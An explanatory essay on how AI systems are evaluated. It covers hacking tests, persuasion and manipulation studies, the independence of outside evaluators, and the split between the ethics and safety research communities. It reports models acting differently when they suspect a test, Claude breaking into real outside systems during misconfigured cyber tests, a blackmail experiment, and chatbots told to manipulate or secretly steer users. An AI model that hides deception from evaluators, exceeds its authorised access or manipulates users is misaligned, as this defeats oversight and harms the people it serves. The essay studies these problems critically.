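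### A test for help with cyberattacks

Evaluators often measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice system and finds hidden text. The score is the share of exercises it solves. But an agent could help with cyberattacks by finding unknown flaws, carrying out a whole break-in alone, or teaching a beginner, and the score doesn't distinguish among these.

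Suppose a government wants to know whether a model would help beginners attack small hospitals. It could define the danger as the model's effect on a beginner's chance of taking over a hospital's network within a week:

*added danger = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)*

To measure this, testers could build a copy of a hospital network and recruit 200 people with a year's programming experience. They would give the model to a random half and let everyone use a search engine. If 12 of the 100 people with the model succeeded and 4 of the other 100 did, the model would have raised the success rate from 4% to 12%, or by 8 percentage points. With groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be from about 1 to 15 points.

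Wallach and colleagues recommend seven ways to question such a result:

| Kind of validity | Question about the hospital test |
|---|---|
| Face | Does the copy look realistic to people who run hospital networks? |
| Content | Does it include the ways attackers really get in, such as tricking staff? |
| Convergent | Do the models that help most here also help most in other sound tests of hacking? |
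| Discriminant | Does the result reflect help with hacking, or just help with programming? |
| Predictive | Do criminals get further with the models that score highest? |
| Hypothesis | Do the results confirm what experts already know, such as that experienced hackers beat beginners? |
| Consequential | Could publishing the test teach attackers, or lead officials to neglect dangers it leaves out? |

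No test will fully satisfy all seven, and Wallach and her co-authors don't set a passing threshold. They ask for stronger evidence when more depends on the result.

The result also depends on which version of the model the volunteers use. Developers usually run cyber evaluations without the safeguards they add to released products, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Such a test estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards, and would overstate what an ordinary customer could do.

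### Cost, software and leaked answers

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), from Narayanan and Kapoor's group at Princeton, criticized agent benchmarks for rewarding accuracy and ignoring cost, which encouraged needlessly complicated agents. It also found that many benchmarks kept too few tasks secret, or none, so agents could succeed through shortcuts that wouldn't work elsewhere.

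A follow-up, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports cost alongside accuracy. In one comparison, an agent cost nine times as much as another, with a difference in accuracy of two percentage points. The software around the model also drastically affected both cost and accuracy, and agents often ran into bugs in that software or in the benchmark.

These problems are more serious in tests for danger, because a model held back by poor software in a hacking test looks safer than it is, while the same fault in a shopping agent only loses its developer a sale. The cost of an attack also matters, because many more criminals can afford to spend $100 than $100,000.

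*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) distinguishes skill in software development, which people want to know about, from what METR's time horizons measure, which is performance on a particular set of tasks. One of its checks is whether the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI. Transformer notes that about 34 percent of the tasks in a collection METR drew on had public solutions, as METR acknowledged. Models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

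### Tests that models recognize, and tests that are real

A model may react to being tested for deception. *The Evaluation Differential* cites a 9 percent rate at which Claude Opus 4.7 remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. That figure counts only explicit remarks, so the model could have recognized more tests.

Suppose that a model deceives people in 10 percent of its opportunities when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 90 percent of the tests, evaluators would see deception in only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of them, while users would encounter it ten times as often. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1 percent estimate more precise, but no closer to the rate users encounter.

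Evaluators can also see deception where there is none. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies partly on whether they distinguish strategic deception from sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Researchers must also address the possibility that the model was following instructions or repeating a familiar pattern. Bender made a similar objection when she called the blackmail experiment "interactive fiction". Researchers could test her explanation by making the emails less like a thriller and counting how often the model still threatened the executive.

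Anthropic had the opposite problem in four cyber evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, and it gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The incidents are good evidence that Claude can break into real systems, but weaker evidence that it would knowingly attack an outsider, because it had reason to think the targets were fake. To judge whether it would, investigators have to establish what signs of a real target each model encountered and how it responded.

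### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Safety evaluators have started asking the same kinds of questions about companies' conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case on misalignment from a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit some of the harm. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

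In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

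In Wallach's terms, much of this is about discriminant validity, since a trustworthy model and one too weak to do much damage can produce the same reassuring results. It is just as basic to doubt whether an evaluation can detect a problem at all. Finding no problem is reassuring only if someone has tested the evaluation on a model known to have one.

Evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous also goes out of date as models improve, and METR was already struggling to measure how capable they were. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

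In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Where such a threshold lies depends on how it is defined, and Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research in the August report.

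### Whether invited evaluators are independent

For the October review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff have since received nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company has no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In November it removed details from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, saying that they could help other AI developers.

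In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and share a research center with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

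METR's criticisms are some evidence that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. The concern about authority remains, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release. Its involvement has still been useful. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for break-ins and found three. It found a fourth only because, while assembling material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some records. A much larger search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

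### Protection for uninvited testers

Most people who find flaws in AI have no such arrangement. In March 2024, 23 researchers described their own difficulties in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that reveals serious flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, and other researchers feared lawsuits.

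The group asked companies for two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its systems in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for testing. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, the group suggested that universities or nonprofits vouch for testers, or that companies explain suspensions and hear appeals.

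Longpre and colleagues also argued that fear affects what people study. A researcher worried about losing an account may test mild prompts instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of disturbing images. Invitation-only programs don't solve this, because the company chooses whom to invite and may prefer people who share its outlook. Outsiders had already found many weaknesses, such as safeguards that failed in languages with little training text.

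In 2025 many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure program at each company, and a center to pass reports on to other developers whose models might share the flaw. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, adopted part of the safe harbor idea. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. But the code is voluntary, and its safety section applies only to the most capable models. METR's place inside Anthropic is a bigger change in access than most outside testers have seen, but it helps evaluators the company has chosen and is unlikely to help someone who studies, for example, how a chatbot treats asylum seekers.

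### Changes at the government institutes

Governments could pay for tests that companies have little reason to run. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which came close to what ethics scholars had requested. It combines tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and field tests in which ordinary people use it. The pilot used harmless tasks, such as discussing television shows without giving away the plot. These tasks were a sensible way to develop the methods, but success at them is little evidence of how a model would perform in a benefits office.

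In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, objected to the exclusion of bias. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new priorities also included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

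Wired had reported in March that NIST removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from its instructions to the American institute's research partners and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". Officials kept the name of the background concept, bias, but changed its definition. One evaluator might test whether a model recommends lower salaries to women, and another whether its answers about taxes lean left. Both could publish a "bias score", but neither score would measure the other problem.

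Research on discrimination thus lost official support in both countries, though nobody seems to have measured how much of it stopped. Universities and some companies continued it. The British institute kept studying some social effects of AI, including persuasion, alongside its security work. In 2026 it reported that agents had behaved in unsanctioned ways during its cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5.

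### Whether dangerous-capability tests deserve priority

Since nobody can test everything, Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting either with high-risk uses in medicine, law, education and finance, or with risks to the most vulnerable people. The two governments started with weapons and cyberattacks.

The governments' choice has a good argument behind it. After a vaccine's release, doctors report side effects, and officials can change their advice. American officials learned this way that some COVID-19 vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation in young men. But waiting for incident reports to show that a model can help start a pandemic would be too dangerous. Tests for such abilities may also require secret information about weapons, which a university can't easily obtain but a government can.

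Ethics scholars can reply that dangerous-capability tests add to the kind of evaluation that is already most common, since fewer than 6 percent of the evaluations in Rauh and colleagues' review considered how people interact with a system. Studies of users could also detect harms that are more certain, since people already use chatbots for medical and legal advice. And capability testing protects people only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to a high score.

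The break-ins of 2026 strengthen the case for cyber tests because they show that the abilities these tests measure are real. But the break-ins happened during evaluations, and nobody could have learned from a hacking score that the test environment was connected to the internet. Someone had to examine the people and procedures around the model to find that out.

It makes sense to prioritize pre-release tests where a single failure could be irreversible, and to rely more on monitoring where harm builds up gradually and people can still correct it. This is a strong reason to spend public money on dangerous-capability tests, but not to spend all of it there. Monitoring also needs staff, data and a definition of the harm, and an institute that stops measuring discrimination won't have the data to tell whether stopping was a mistake.

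## How persuasive AI is and what makes its persuasion wrong

Scholars disagree about whether it matters more for a company to test how persuasive a model is before releasing it or to watch how it influences people afterward. They also have to explain what would be wrong with a persuasive chatbot, since doctors, teachers and campaigners persuade people every day. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Most of the group worked at Google, but it also included the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Daniel Susser.

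### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues call persuasion rational when it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits people's biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken their control over their decisions. Deception is a kind of manipulation, but a speaker can also manipulate someone with true statements, for example by playing on their guilt. An appeal to emotion isn't always manipulative, because fear of a real danger can be a good reason to act.

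They also distinguish outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which come from how the AI influenced her. A process harm can occur even if she benefits.

Suppose that Marta, a widow who talks to a chatbot most evenings, mentions that she may cancel her $20 monthly subscription. The developer has instructed the chatbot to keep subscribers. El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms of persuasion, and the chatbot could use any of them:

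| Mechanism | What the chatbot might do | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Tell her, falsely, that canceling will erase her old conversations | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Tell her that her friends would disapprove | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Tell her it would be lonely without her | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Praise her good judgment, then ask her to stay | Intermediate |
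| Altered choices | Show the $20 plan beside a $60 plan that makes it look cheap | Intermediate |
| Personalization | Point out that she used a paid feature 22 times last month | Lower |

If the figure in the last row is true, the chatbot has persuaded her rationally, but she could still suffer an outcome harm if she keeps the subscription and then can't pay her heating bill. If the remark about loneliness persuades her to stay and she is glad she did, she has suffered a process harm without a bad outcome.

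El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their ranking is imprecise and that real conversations mix the two kinds of persuasion. The remark about loneliness, for instance, could also count as deception, since they think AI systems have no emotions. They focus on process because developers can examine a chatbot's replies before release but can't foresee every user's circumstances. They also expect manipulative processes to lead to bad outcomes.

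Some of the same researchers later tested whether manipulation and persuasion go together. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A control group read information cards, while the others discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive.

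In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it wasn't. Both versions persuaded people better than the cards did, but the more manipulative version was not significantly more persuasive than the other. In the investment and health studies, it did do better on some measures. Developers therefore can't estimate how many people a chatbot will persuade by counting its manipulative replies. The moral objection to manipulation remains, because Marta could fairly complain about a lie even if she canceled anyway.

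### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of political persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the AI moved them about 9 points further toward its side than a control group moved. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

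The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 | It improved among models that then received identical further training |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different further training | 3.5 | The share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points |
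| Software that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies, tested on open models | 2.3 | The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | With the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate instead of 78 percent |

Personalization, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points. The best-known evidence that it makes AI more persuasive has also become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents details about the participant, such as age and politics. When GPT-4 had those details and wasn't equally as persuasive as the human opponents, it was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. But in their *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026)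 fixed a calculation error and found that the difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them was not statistically significant, so the study can't show that personalization made GPT-4 more persuasive.

In the larger study, the number of checkable claims the AI made mattered most. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30 percent of them were inaccurate. Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have helped, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

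In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that it is good news if AI persuades best with facts. He considers the pessimistic reply that each side will look for convenient facts and invent them if it finds none, but he doubts this would make facts worthless.

Later evidence weakens the case for his optimism. In a 2026 study by some of the Science paper's researchers, whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners who can't check a rapid stream of claims may be responding partly to the quantity, even though the exchange looks like rational persuasion.

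### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

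The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had since practiced against it.

Most of the effect was temporary. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

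AI can also persuade people to act. In a fundraising experiment in the same study, it increased donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions more than most strategies but produced the fewest signatures. The AI mainly persuaded people who already agreed with the petition to sign it, so a study that measured only changes of opinion would have missed much of its influence.

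Advertisements are a more realistic comparison for a campaign than champion debaters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. On a question about college tuition for immigrants, AI conversations raised support by about 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by about 14. Instructions to use information made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive, which qualifies the finding about facts.

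### Emotional reliance and companionship

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an early post on a forum for safety researchers, argued that friends and partners probably influence people much more than brief messages do, and that persuaders have lacked the time to build such relationships. An AI companion has that time, so a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor model of Marta's evenings with hers.

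In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk and colleagues argue for aligning AI systems with people's goals while taking into account how the two influence each other. Developers usually assume that a user's goals are fixed before she meets the AI, and train the model to serve them. After a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot, a user may want more time with it and less with her sister. If the chatbot then gives her what she wants, it is satisfying a preference it helped create. Her earlier preferences aren't automatically the right standard either, because good friendships change people too.

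Ordinary tests would probably miss this. Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) that most evaluations look at one reply at a time. A tester would find nothing wrong with a single message telling Marta that the chatbot had enjoyed the evening, because the harm, if there is one, comes from hundreds of such messages. Ibrahim and colleagues want evaluators to follow whole conversations and measure changes in people's beliefs, decisions, moods and dependence.

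Researchers have begun to do this over short periods. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Those whose model used their earlier conversations or their survey answers differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. Experiments this short can't show how a year of companionship affects people.

### Whether laboratory effects carry over to campaigns

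Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot unless somebody paid them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

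The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure that compares the shift with how widely opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The smaller effect could be due to chance.

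One reason was that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40 percent of the group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. But this explains only part of the difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered its arguments by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a discussion.

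Even these restrained remarks hurt the chatbot's maker, because users found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A determined company could train a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues didn't do. But they chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid people to keep using the chatbot, both of which probably made persuasion easier.

A campaign's average effect on voters depends on reach as well as persuasiveness:

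*average shift = share of voters reached × shift among those voters × share of the shift that lasts*

If a campaign got 2 percent of voters into a conversation that shifted their votes by 21 points, the immediate shift across all voters would be 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points. In the study with debaters, roughly a seventh of the effect remained after several months. If the same fraction lasted until election day, the shift would be 0.06 points, which would matter only in an extremely close race. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that campaigns would struggle to reach enough people with AI.

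A real campaign could provide better field evidence by randomly assigning precincts to AI or ordinary canvassers, spending the same amount on each method, and comparing the vote counts. Researchers would also need chatbot companies to report how often users discuss politics. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

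In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon. He worries most that it could steadily erode trust in institutions. Even a campaign experiment would miss that harm.

### A dangerous capability or a business practice

Some researchers treat persuasion as a dangerous capability, like hacking, that developers should test for before release. Google DeepMind included results on manipulation in its documentation for Gemini 3. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that nearly all the models it tested persuaded a "voter" more than half the time. But the voter was another language model, so the test may reveal little about how people would respond.

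The best argument for testing is the warning from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that a model with the wrong goals could persuade its own auditors. The finding that persuasive conversations are rare in daily life doesn't reduce this risk, because auditors have to read what the model writes, and misleading a few of them could be enough.

In the 2025 study, a small open model became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o once the researchers added software to choose its most persuasive replies. A propagandist could do the same without any company's permission, so testing the strongest models before release would do less to protect the public.

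Other scholars are more concerned about who pays for persuasion, and an experiment with shoppers supports them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored:

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
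| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The five models in the experiment were about equally persuasive, so the large differences came from the seller's instructions. The labels made no statistically significant difference. Salvi and colleagues note that AI is expensive to run, and that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots after calling such advertising a "last resort". Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar had expected this kind of conflict of interest when they argued that users should control their own agents.

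These results don't contradict the small effect that Velez and colleagues found. A chatbot can promote a political view only when the conversation provides a chance, whereas a shopper has already asked for a recommendation and may not care much which book she gets. The political experiment is therefore weak evidence that hidden advertising would fail.

The law may not cover it either. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Losing $20 a month might not qualify, even if a company took that much from each of a million people like Marta.

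Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect hidden persuasion by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. This could catch a chatbot that suddenly began praising one policy, but it would be less likely to catch one that steers each reader toward a different sponsored book. Auditors would therefore also need to see the company's logs and its instructions to the chatbot.

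## Whether the two research communities have moved closer

An auditor trying to catch a chatbot that secretly steers its users could use methods from both research communities. AI ethics scholars have audited commercial software for years, and safety researchers study models that hide what they are doing. Two studies have measured how much the communities draw on each other, and both found a wide gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers discuss, while Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers together. Both studies' main figures pool several years of papers and stop in 2025, so they don't show whether the communities were moving closer.

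### How often papers engage with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A passing citation earns a 2, and a paper mainly about the other field's arguments earns a 4. The integration score measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns. A paper that stays within its own field earns a 1, and one that proposes a method or policy to serve both earns a 4. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted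 3 or more as high, which gave them four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

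For example, a paper that tests a model for both racist language and help with hacking but ignores the dispute between the fields would probably count as coexistence. If it also discussed why the fields rank those dangers differently and proposed a way to weigh them, it would count as bridging.

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the 3,536 papers whose full text was available. This figure sounds worse than it is, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which their scores can't detect. Someone who makes a skin cancer detector more accurate on dark skin, for example, has no particular reason to mention rogue AI. The same figure for two neighboring fields that get along well would be a helpful comparison. A more telling result is that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field.

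"Radical confrontation" is also a harsh name for some of the work it covers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh associate it with personal attacks, but one of their examples is an ordinary disagreement, in which Raji and her co-authors argue that fears of losing control assume systems work better than they do. Even so, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach. Safety papers more often mentioned ethical concerns alongside their own without examining the ethicists' arguments.

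Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores against their own on 272 papers, including 100 that the model had labelled disengaged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed some of their own scores, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are a less independent check because the researchers had seen the model's reasons before revising their scores.

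Classification errors of this kind affect the small categories more than the disengaged share. If 2 percent of the 3,373 papers classed as disengaged belonged elsewhere, the other three modes would gain 67 papers on top of their current 163, but the disengaged share would fall only to 93.5 percent.

A larger problem is how the study assigns papers to fields. The study counts every FAccT paper as ethics, including the 2023 paper on agentic systems, several of whose authors worried about extinction. It can therefore record safety researchers' work as ethics when they publish at an ethics conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out sociotechnical safety as a separate category because they thought it was unclear what the term means in practice. That choice removes the most obvious place to look for overlap between the two communities.

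### Where their subjects overlap

Each community still has concerns that the other rarely discusses. Racial disparity, facial recognition and people's ability to contest a decision came up almost only in ethics papers, while backdoors in models, collusion among agents and tampering with an agent's reward signal came up almost only in safety papers.

Both fields study other subjects too, but for different reasons. An ethics scholar may want a model's decision explained so that a rejected loan applicant knows what to change, while a safety researcher may want the explanation to help monitor the model. In work on agents, ethics scholars mostly study how agents harm the people who deal with them, while safety researchers study what agents do by themselves or to one another.

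Papers that engaged with the other field often discussed whose values AI should follow. Nearly a third of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. None of the 91 dealt with making models resist attacks, which was the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. This gap matters because a safeguard developed in one field can cause a problem that concerns the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote research showing that methods for reducing toxic language could bias a model against marginalized groups.

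Doubt about evaluations was the most common shared theme, appearing in about three-quarters of the engaged papers from each field. One ethics paper argued that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. A safety paper found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only detect whether the sentence contains a "not". Both criticisms concern construct validity, though the researchers arrived at them separately.

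Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side discussed public oversight, but only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side did, even though ethics scholars have much more experience with audits. They may see no need to present auditing as a bridge to other researchers.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, first using keywords and then a language model. They called a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, such as "predictive policing", and mixed if it matched both. They classified authors the same way, based on all their papers.

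The researchers then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. Their main measure was homophily, and 83.1 percent of the links joined two people from the same camp.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose that pure safety and pure ethics authors share 12 links, of which 6 join two safety authors, 4 join two ethics authors and 2 cross between the camps:

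*homophily = (6 + 4) / 12 ≈ 83%*

With two camps of similar size, random pairing would give about 50 percent, so specialists in this example strongly prefer their own side.

But the example leaves out mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the authors in the real network. If mixed authors took part in another 18 links, only 10 of the 30 links, or 33 percent, would join two specialists from the same camp.

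The published figures suggest that the headline figure of 83.1 percent leaves out links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within their own camp. In the example without mixed authors, these shares are 6 of 8 (75 percent) and 4 of 6 (67 percent). Under the paper's definition of homophily, its three percentages are consistent only if links to mixed authors don't count. The 83.1 percent therefore seems to describe collaboration among specialists, who are slightly less than half of the network, although Roytburg and Miller describe it as "four out of every five collaborations".

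The mixed group also doesn't prove harmony between the two communities, because authors enter it by matching keywords from both lists. The safety keywords include "validation" and "testing", and the ethics keywords include "transparency" and "copyright". A safety researcher whose abstract mentions copyright once can therefore be counted as mixed without any contact with ethics scholars. Authors with more papers also have more chances to match both lists, which helps explain why the mixed share was only 18 percent before Roytburg and Miller removed authors with a single paper.

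Roytburg and Miller's other well-known finding is that a few people connect the two communities. If two researchers have never written together, a chain of co-authors may still connect them. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between the camps. (In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute this to 5 percent of papers, but their results concern authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors in the network, and would be there even if the camps didn't exist.

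The distances between authors are more informative, and more surprising:

| Pair of authors | Share connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| One from each camp | 16.9% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |

A smaller share of pairs from different camps were connected than the 21.5 percent expected with shuffled labels, so the camps are somewhat separate. But ethics authors were even less connected to one another than to safety authors. One likely reason is that ethics scholars come from many disciplines, and lawyers and sociologists often write alone or in small groups. By seven steps, the difference between pairs within a camp and pairs across camps was too small to distinguish from chance.

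The study also covers only conferences, so it omits the preprints where safety researchers publish much of their work and the journals and books that many ethics scholars prefer.

### New subjects at the conferences

More recent evidence comes mostly from conference programs, which are most useful for showing changes in subject. FAccT's program chairs (2026) reported a record 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before. Of the 325 papers they accepted, 115, or 35 percent, listed evaluation as their main focus, making it the largest of six areas.

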